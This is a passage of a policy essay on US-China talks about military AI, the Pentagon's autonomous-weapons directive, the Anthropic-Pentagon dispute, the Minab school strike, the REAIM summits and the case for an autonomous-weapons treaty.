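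He also writes that the models, which he regards as the most powerful hacking weapons ever made, double in capability every four months. At that rate, an eight-month lead makes the American models four times as capable, while an eighteen-month lead would make them about 23 times as capable and a two-year lead 64 times. "Capability" is too vague for these multiples to mean much, but they show why he expects a longer lead to transform the negotiations. He argues that if China were that far behind, it would accept limits on itself in return for even modest limits on American AI, and would comply because superior American models could catch it cheating.

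If China makes so little computing power and is still only eight months behind, something else is closing the gap. McGuire points to smuggled chips and to "distillation attacks", in which a developer trains a model on the answers of a rival's model. His remedy, export controls on chips, would do a lot about smuggling but much less about distillation, and nothing about good Chinese research. His argument about cheating is also hard to reconcile with his claim that any agreement reached now would be impossible to verify. AI may improve American intelligence, but he does not explain how it would reveal what a Chinese data centre was doing.

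A more serious problem comes from Horowitz's hypothesis that states take more risks with AI when they doubt their second-strike capability. McGuire wants Beijing to see American AI as "a profound risk to its national security". Beijing might respond by negotiating, but it might also automate more of its warning and launch procedures for fear that the United States would soon be able to disarm it. McGuire does not discuss this possibility, and it is the main reason to doubt that pressure on AI in general would make nuclear weapons safer.

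### The Washington summit and the incident channel

Sullivan took a different view of talks with China, and in his Lima briefing he described continued contact between the two militaries as the most effective way to avoid a mistake or miscalculation. Such contact is a form of confidence-building measure, a voluntary arrangement, such as a hotline or a notification, that makes rivals more transparent to each other without limiting their weapons. McGuire's evidence that China distrusts arms control is a weaker argument against these measures because they do not require China to give up any capability.

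When Xi visited Washington in September 2026, he and Trump agreed to hold a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a "bilateral communication channel" for AI incidents. The two governments published nearly identical texts, quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The American version calls the dialogue the Super Intelligence Dialogue, after Trump's preferred name for AI. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House announced that both sides had agreed to use this term, but the Chinese version uses "AI".

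Xi's remarks partly support McGuire's suspicions. The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' readout of the talks, *President Xi Jinping Holds Talks with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (2026), quotes him as saying that "AI must be kept under human control". This is far broader and much vaguer than the Lima pledge, and it does not mention nuclear weapons. Xi also said that the two countries should "draw on each other's strengths, not guard against each other", which sounds a lot like a request for access to technology. AI had also come up in the economic and trade consultations before the summit, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). McGuire wanted AI safety kept well apart from the argument over chips, which is harder when the same officials handle both.

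The channel could still be useful. If an AI agent accidentally broke into a military network that carried both conventional and nuclear orders, the victim might take the intrusion for the start of an attack, and a quick explanation could prevent a terrible mistake. It is unclear whether the channel covers such a case. Berkowitz noted that neither side had specified which incidents would qualify or what each would tell the other. By mid-November, public statements still did not reveal who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

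A channel also works only if the other side answers. After the United States shot down a Chinese surveillance balloon in February 2023, the Pentagon asked for a call between the two defence ministers, and Beijing declined. Even if a call goes through during a crisis, the other government may not believe the explanation it hears, since a government planning an attack would offer the same one.

Advance notice of missile tests avoids some of these difficulties. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1988 to notify each other of long-range ballistic missile launches, and China notified Washington before it fired an intercontinental missile into the Pacific in September 2024. If such notice were routine, American and Chinese warning officers would have fewer unexplained launches to interpret, whatever software they used. Each side could also easily check by satellite whether the other's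 launches matched its notices.

### The Shenzhen understanding

The new dialogue was supposed to hold its next session in November 2026. Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said on 10 November that Trump and Xi's coming meeting in Shenzhen would advance it. He expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command", according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The presidents met on 19 November and discussed AI. Neither the Chinese account of the meeting nor the press report of Bessent's remarks after it mentions a separate session of the dialogue, so it is unclear whether one took place.

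AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters story, quotes Bessent saying that both sides agree "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". This seems to refute McGuire, since the agreement Bessent describes extends human control well beyond nuclear weapons.

The evidence for this understanding is thin. The report from China's state news agency, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), includes only Xi's general line about AI remaining under human control and mentions no agreement on military AI. After the Lima meeting, by contrast, both governments published the nuclear pledge in matching words. Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that nine days after Trump and Xi met, neither government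 had explained how the understanding would work. Neither country had joined the governments that endorsed the document at the 2026 summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM).

Even if Xi did agree, the promise as Bessent described it would change very little, because people already decide whether to start major military operations. It would therefore not contradict McGuire's claim that neither country would give up a real military advantage. The administration's policy on chips is also close to what he recommended. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department further restricted Chinese access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese customers rent in overseas data centres, though China may still buy Nvidia's H200 chip under licence.

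Bessent's wording also shifted as he spoke. He first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and then that AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions". The second rule would cover far fewer weapons. Both navies have close-range guns that can detect and shoot at incoming missiles by themselves, because a sailor would be too slow. The first rule would restrict those guns, but the second would not restrict them or most of the autonomous weapons that armies are now building.

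## Autonomous weapons and rules for military AI

Navies have used such guns since the 1980s, but people still disagree about whether to call them autonomous weapons. In an October 2026 CFR article, *The Autonomous Weapons Debate (Still) Has a Definition Problem*, Horowitz and Kahn complain that people use the same few terms for anything from a cruise missile that can fly without GPS to a machine like the Terminator that picks its own victims. They think the confusion has already affected Congress, where the Senate's draft defence bill contains dozens of pages of detailed rules on military AI.

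### A matter of degree

Horowitz and Kahn would ask how autonomous a weapon is rather than whether it is autonomous. They mean how much discretion it has in selecting and engaging targets, which depends partly on the technology and partly on how people decide to use it. Some of this autonomy dates back decades. In the Vietnam War, American bombs steered themselves onto bridges that people had picked out. Since the 1980s, the Army's Patriot missile system has worked much like the Navy's shipborne gun, the Close-In Weapon System.

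Horowitz gave more examples in a March 2026 interview with Jordan Schneider, *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth*. A pilot can fire a missile at a suspected radar, and the missile later switches on its seeker and attacks the radar it finds. Nobody supervises it after launch, so nobody would stop it if the radar were on the roof of a school. A newer kind of weapon can fly to an area and run camera images through a classifier until it recognises a Russian tank. Jamming has pushed Ukraine toward such weapons, because a drone that can fly the last kilometre by itself does not need its pilot's signal for that stretch.

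These examples suggest that autonomy can't be measured on a single scale. A shipborne gun chooses among many more targets than the radar-hunting missile, but sailors can watch the gun and switch it off, while nobody can stop the missile. It is hard to say which is more autonomous. A useful rule would have to deal separately with what a weapon may attack, how long and how widely it may search, and whether anybody can intervene.

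Horowitz is fairly relaxed about weapons that operate out of contact with their operators. In Lindsay's CFR podcast *The New Weapons of War, With Michael Horowitz*, he pointed out that nobody supervises a bullet after a soldier fires it. He said that when American leaders promise a human in the loop, they mean that a person will always be responsible for the use of force, not that somebody will watch every weapon until it hits.

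The comparison with a bullet works less well for a weapon that searches, because a drone that hunts for an hour may find people who were not there at launch, while a bullet hits where the soldier aimed almost at once. Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026), in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, describes a swarm of ten drones that killed at least two soldiers near Bakhmut, in eastern Ukraine, two years earlier. The drones' maker said of the area selected for the attack, "we know everything will be dead". Castellanos-Jankiewicz argues that international law governs human decisions and does not fit such weapons. Horowitz's position implies that the law still applies, because somebody chose the field, launched the swarm and is answerable for the result. This reasoning is good when the battlefield is empty, but it is much weaker when the swarm is launched near a village.

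### Three stages of an attack

Horowitz and Kahn also separate the use of a weapon from the decisions that precede it. Leaders first decide to start a military operation. Commanders then choose targets, and some militaries use decision support systems to identify and recommend them. Finally, operators attack those targets with weapons that may have some degree of autonomy or none.

Decision-support software is treated separately from weapons because it cannot fire anything, and people decide whether to act on its recommendations. It also fails differently. An autonomous weapon may attack something nobody chose, while bad targeting software may lead people to choose the wrong target, which an ordinary guided missile then hits accurately.

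The promise Bessent described after the Shenzhen meeting covers only the first stage, so both countries could keep it and still let software choose the targets.

### Directive 3000.09

Pentagon policy uses categories where Horowitz and Kahn would use degrees. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), or Directive 3000.09, came from the office that Horowitz oversaw, so it is no surprise that he finds it sensible. It contains three main definitions:

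- An autonomous weapon system can, once activated, select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator.
- An operator-supervised autonomous weapon system can do the same, but an operator can stop it before it causes unacceptable damage.
- A semi-autonomous weapon system engages only the individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected.

A "specific target group" may be a particular formation of enemy tanks but not a type of tank, so a drone that searches for any Russian tank is autonomous. A homing missile is semi-autonomous if its operators use tactics that make the seeker likely to find only the targets they chose. The same missile could thus belong in either category depending on how people use it, which supports Horowitz and Kahn's point about human choices.

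The directive does not ban any of these weapons. Most new autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before they enter service. The officials must check, among other things, that the weapon can finish its attack within the time and area the commander intended, and will otherwise stop or request further instructions. The weapons also need a legal review and realistic tests, including tests against enemy countermeasures. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review if there is an urgent military need.

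The Close-In Weapon System is autonomous under these definitions but can avoid the senior review. The directive exempts supervised systems that defend crewed ships or staffed bases against sudden or massed attacks, as long as they fire at equipment, not people. The Pentagon therefore uses a yes-or-no test to decide which weapons need special approval, then asks questions of degree about those that do. Any workable law would probably need both, because an official has to know whether the rule applies before judging how strictly to apply it.

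All weapons the directive covers must let people exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised the Pentagon for keeping this phrase from the 2012 version without making it clearer. The vagueness is deliberate. American diplomats explained in 2016 that the right level of judgement depends on the circumstances, according to *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (Just Security, July 2026). A sailor defending a ship from missiles needs a different rule from someone operating a drone over a town. But if the Pentagon also decides what is appropriate, outsiders have no standard for showing that its decision is wrong.

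Just Security also describes a case that the definitions do not settle. A commander sends a drone swarm against a formation of tanks seen twenty minutes earlier, but the tanks scatter before the drones arrive. The directive does not specify whether the drones may hunt for each tank separately or whether that would count as selecting new targets. A weapon's design does not reliably show its category either. Anduril said in 2023 that its Altius drone could carry out a whole mission by itself, but that an operator still had to approve each attack.

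In June 2026 Trump signed a memorandum that told the Pentagon to review and update the directive within ninety days. It also barred companies from disabling AI models that the armed forces had already deployed, according to *Trump signs memo putting 'most advanced AI' into military hands* (Constantin, 2026). The Pentagon has since begun setting up an Autonomous Warfare Command, and *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reported on the deadlines for that work in December. The exact wording of the definitions will matter more as the number of these weapons grows.

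### Anthropic and the Pentagon

The rule about disabling models followed a public dispute in February 2026 between the Pentagon and Anthropic, which makes the Claude language models. Anthropic refused to let the military use Claude in "fully autonomous weapons" or for mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon wanted to use the model for any lawful purpose and argued that the law and its own policies, not a supplier, should set the limits.

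Anthropic and the Pentagon were partly using different terms. Anthropic meant weapons that remove people entirely from selecting and attacking targets. The Pentagon's category of autonomous weapon systems is wider and includes guns with a sailor standing by to switch them off. A reader who equated the terms might wrongly conclude that Anthropic objected to guns that have protected ships for forty years.

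Horowitz told Schneider that he had no problem with Anthropic's position but objected to the phrase "fully autonomous weapons", because "nobody knows what they mean". He agreed with Anthropic, which did not oppose such weapons in principle, that language models were too unreliable to run them. He thought the dispute was unnecessary because, as far as he knew, the Pentagon had not asked for such weapons.

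He may be right about the Pentagon's plans at the time, but a supplier also has to think about later plans. The government can rewrite a directive, and this one already allows waivers. Schneider asked what use the rules were if a defense secretary might ignore them. Horowitz replied that a company with that fear should not do business with the Pentagon at all. That goes too far, because a company might reasonably trust the armed forces with logistics software but not with a weapon, where a broken promise would do far more harm. The Pentagon's best argument is that commanders cannot plan a war around software that a company may withdraw halfway through it.

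Horowitz had some sympathy for a compromise in which companies would supply models only through the cloud. He thought a cloud-only model almost by definition could not power an autonomous weapon, because a weapon that lost its connection could not use the model. This does not quite follow from the Pentagon's definition, which depends on whether an operator has to intervene, not on where the model runs. A model in a data centre could select targets for a drone while the connection lasted. It could also help choose targets before anyone launched a weapon.

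### The school in Minab

Claude was reportedly already part of that work. US Central Command used the Maven Smart System, Palantir's AI-enabled software for combining military information, in the war with Iran that began on 28 February 2026. Horowitz and Kahn cite Maven as their example of decision support. It reportedly helped strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. One American strike hit a school in Minab and, according to press accounts, killed about 120 children.

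Press reports citing US officials have blamed the strike on outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. The Pentagon had not published its findings by 26 November, and AI's role is still disputed.

If the press reports are right, the mistake happened when people chose the target, so neither a ban on autonomous weapons nor Anthropic's refusal to let Claude run them would have saved the children. The three stages are most useful for showing that the public argument in February was about a future use of AI in weapons, while targeting posed a much more immediate danger.

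It is harder to say how much AI contributed. If an old database listed the building as a military site, analysts working without AI could have made the same mistake, and good software might even have flagged newer images of a school. But software can also present old information so neatly that nobody checks its age. Critics at a Washington hearing in September warned that AI targeting may move faster than people can check it (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

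A thousand targets in a day averages one every 86 seconds, but staff may have spent longer on each one. They may have prepared many of the targets before the war, and different teams could check them at the same time. Fifty teams working around the clock would have had 72 minutes for each target. An investigation would need to establish how long people spent on the school and what they saw on their screens.

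### Does the distinction hide the larger risk?

Horowitz takes the risks of AI decision support seriously. He told Schneider that he worries more about senior leaders who know little about AI and trust it too much than about a rogue drone swarm. Soldiers who use weapons have training and standard procedures, but these do not necessarily apply to senior leaders.

But the distinction has a legal effect that neither he nor Kahn's definitions correct. Directive 3000.09 excludes autonomous systems "that are not weapon systems", so targeting software on a commander's screen does not need the tests and approvals required for a new drone. The boundary is also a little arbitrary. A weapon with built-in software that finds possible targets and shows them to its operator is semi-autonomous and subject to the directive's testing rules, but the directive does not cover the same software on a separate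 computer.

| Stage | A way AI might contribute | Does Directive 3000.09 apply? |
|---|---|---|
| Starting an operation | Summarising intelligence for leaders | No |
| Choosing targets | Recommending targets through a system such as Maven | Not to software separate from a weapon |
| Using a weapon | Recognising, selecting or homing in on a target | Yes, with exceptions such as mines |

The UN talks on autonomous weapons have had a similar gap. SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, noted that a draft description of these weapons from the talks would not cover decision-support systems, which Israel has reportedly used for targeting in Gaza.

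Horowitz answers that other rules already apply. The law of war requires commanders to distinguish civilians from soldiers and to avoid disproportionate harm, whatever tools they use. Calling all targeting software a weapon would also be clumsy, since the label might cover maps and spreadsheets. Both points are fair, but the law of war applies to drones too, and the Pentagon still thought that drones needed special tests. Separate rules for targeting software, with tests of how often users catch its mistakes and a clear display of how old the intelligence is, would fill the gap in the rules without classifying the software as a weapon.

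### REAIM and the middle powers

The REAIM summits are one place to discuss such rules, because they cover all military AI, not only weapons. The Netherlands started them in 2023, South Korea and Singapore hosted the second in 2024, and Spain hosted the third in A Coruña in February 2026. The summits' documents are unenforceable and mostly contain common-sense commitments, such as using AI in line with the law of war.

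Horowitz and Kahn report in *Military AI Adoption Is Outpacing Global Cooperation* that about sixty countries endorsed each of the first two documents, but only thirty-five endorsed the third. Neither the United States nor China endorsed the third, and both sent much smaller delegations than in 2024. China had already declined to endorse the 2024 document, so the lack of American endorsement was the bigger change. Horowitz and Kahn link the drop in endorsements to the Trump administration's disruption of America's alliances. Governments unsure of their standing with Washington hesitate to sign principles that it may later oppose.

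They want the middle powers to continue REAIM even without the great powers. The middle powers created it, so they do not need permission. Their armed forces are adopting AI now, often under incomplete policies or none, and could learn from each other how to test it and train people to use it. The organisers would always invite the great powers, but should not worry too much about whether they came.

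Horowitz and Kahn also suggest that REAIM take over some of the training and advice provided under the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy, an American-led set of voluntary commitments that Horowitz wrote. Countries that endorsed the declaration had been helping each other put such commitments into practice, but Washington is now stepping back. Horowitz has an interest in seeing his own project survive, but the idea is sensible because a country can use good testing methods whether or not the United States attends a summit.

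The plan's weakness is that the countries with the most military AI would not take part. Thirty-five governments could reduce accidents in their own forces by being careful, but they could do little about a crisis between the United States and China.

### The case for a treaty

Horowitz and Kahn see REAIM as a bridge between armed forces that want to use AI and UN diplomats who mainly want to restrict it. The diplomats meet in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 member states. On 4 September 2026, an expert group there adopted a report that included an agreed description of autonomous weapons, though not yet a definition. *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) discusses the report.

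Human Rights Watch wants those talks to produce a binding treaty. The treaty would ban autonomous weapons that operate without meaningful human control or that target people, and regulate the rest. By the middle of the convention's review conference in November 2026, 98 states supported a binding agreement, according to Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*.

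The convention works by consensus, however, so one government can block the others. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) reports that Russia refused to accept the word "negotiate" in the final report. The conference agreed instead to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", without settling what the instrument would contain or whether it would be binding.

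Horowitz and Kahn think the UN talks move far too slowly and may no longer reflect what armies are doing. A broad ban could also cover systems they consider useful, such as ship defences, or guided weapons that kill fewer civilians than the bombing they replaced. Human Rights Watch's proposal partly avoids this problem, because a gun that shoots down missiles under a sailor's supervision does not target people. Drones that look for tanks or trucks are harder cases, because those vehicles usually have people inside.

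Supporters of a treaty can reply that voluntary promises are no more dependable. REAIM lost about two-fifths of its endorsements in one round, and a president can change a Pentagon directive with a memorandum. Human Rights Watch also warned that the United States would lose exclusive control of autonomous weapons once they left the country. A treaty would bind a foreign army that acquired them if its government had joined, but an American policy would not. The ninety-eight states could also proceed without waiting for Russia by negotiating outside the convention, as governments did for the 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel mines.

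Both sides can cite the mine treaty as evidence. Many countries destroyed their stocks even though the United States, Russia and China never joined. But Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states have since left because they fear a Russian attack. Horowitz similarly hypothesizes that states less sure of their second-strike capability accept riskier automation. A treaty on autonomous weapons would therefore probably lose members when they most wanted to use the weapons.

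A treaty on autonomous weapons would also be harder to verify than a ban on mines. Inspectors can count mines in a warehouse, but a drone that needs its operator's permission to fire may look identical to one that does not. If McGuire is right that China will not give up useful military AI beyond nuclear launch decisions, the treaty would also leave out one of the largest arsenals of these weapons. It could still make them harder to buy and more embarrassing to use, which a REAIM document cannot do. REAIM members, however, can start addressing targeting software now, without first agreeing on what an autonomous weapon is.
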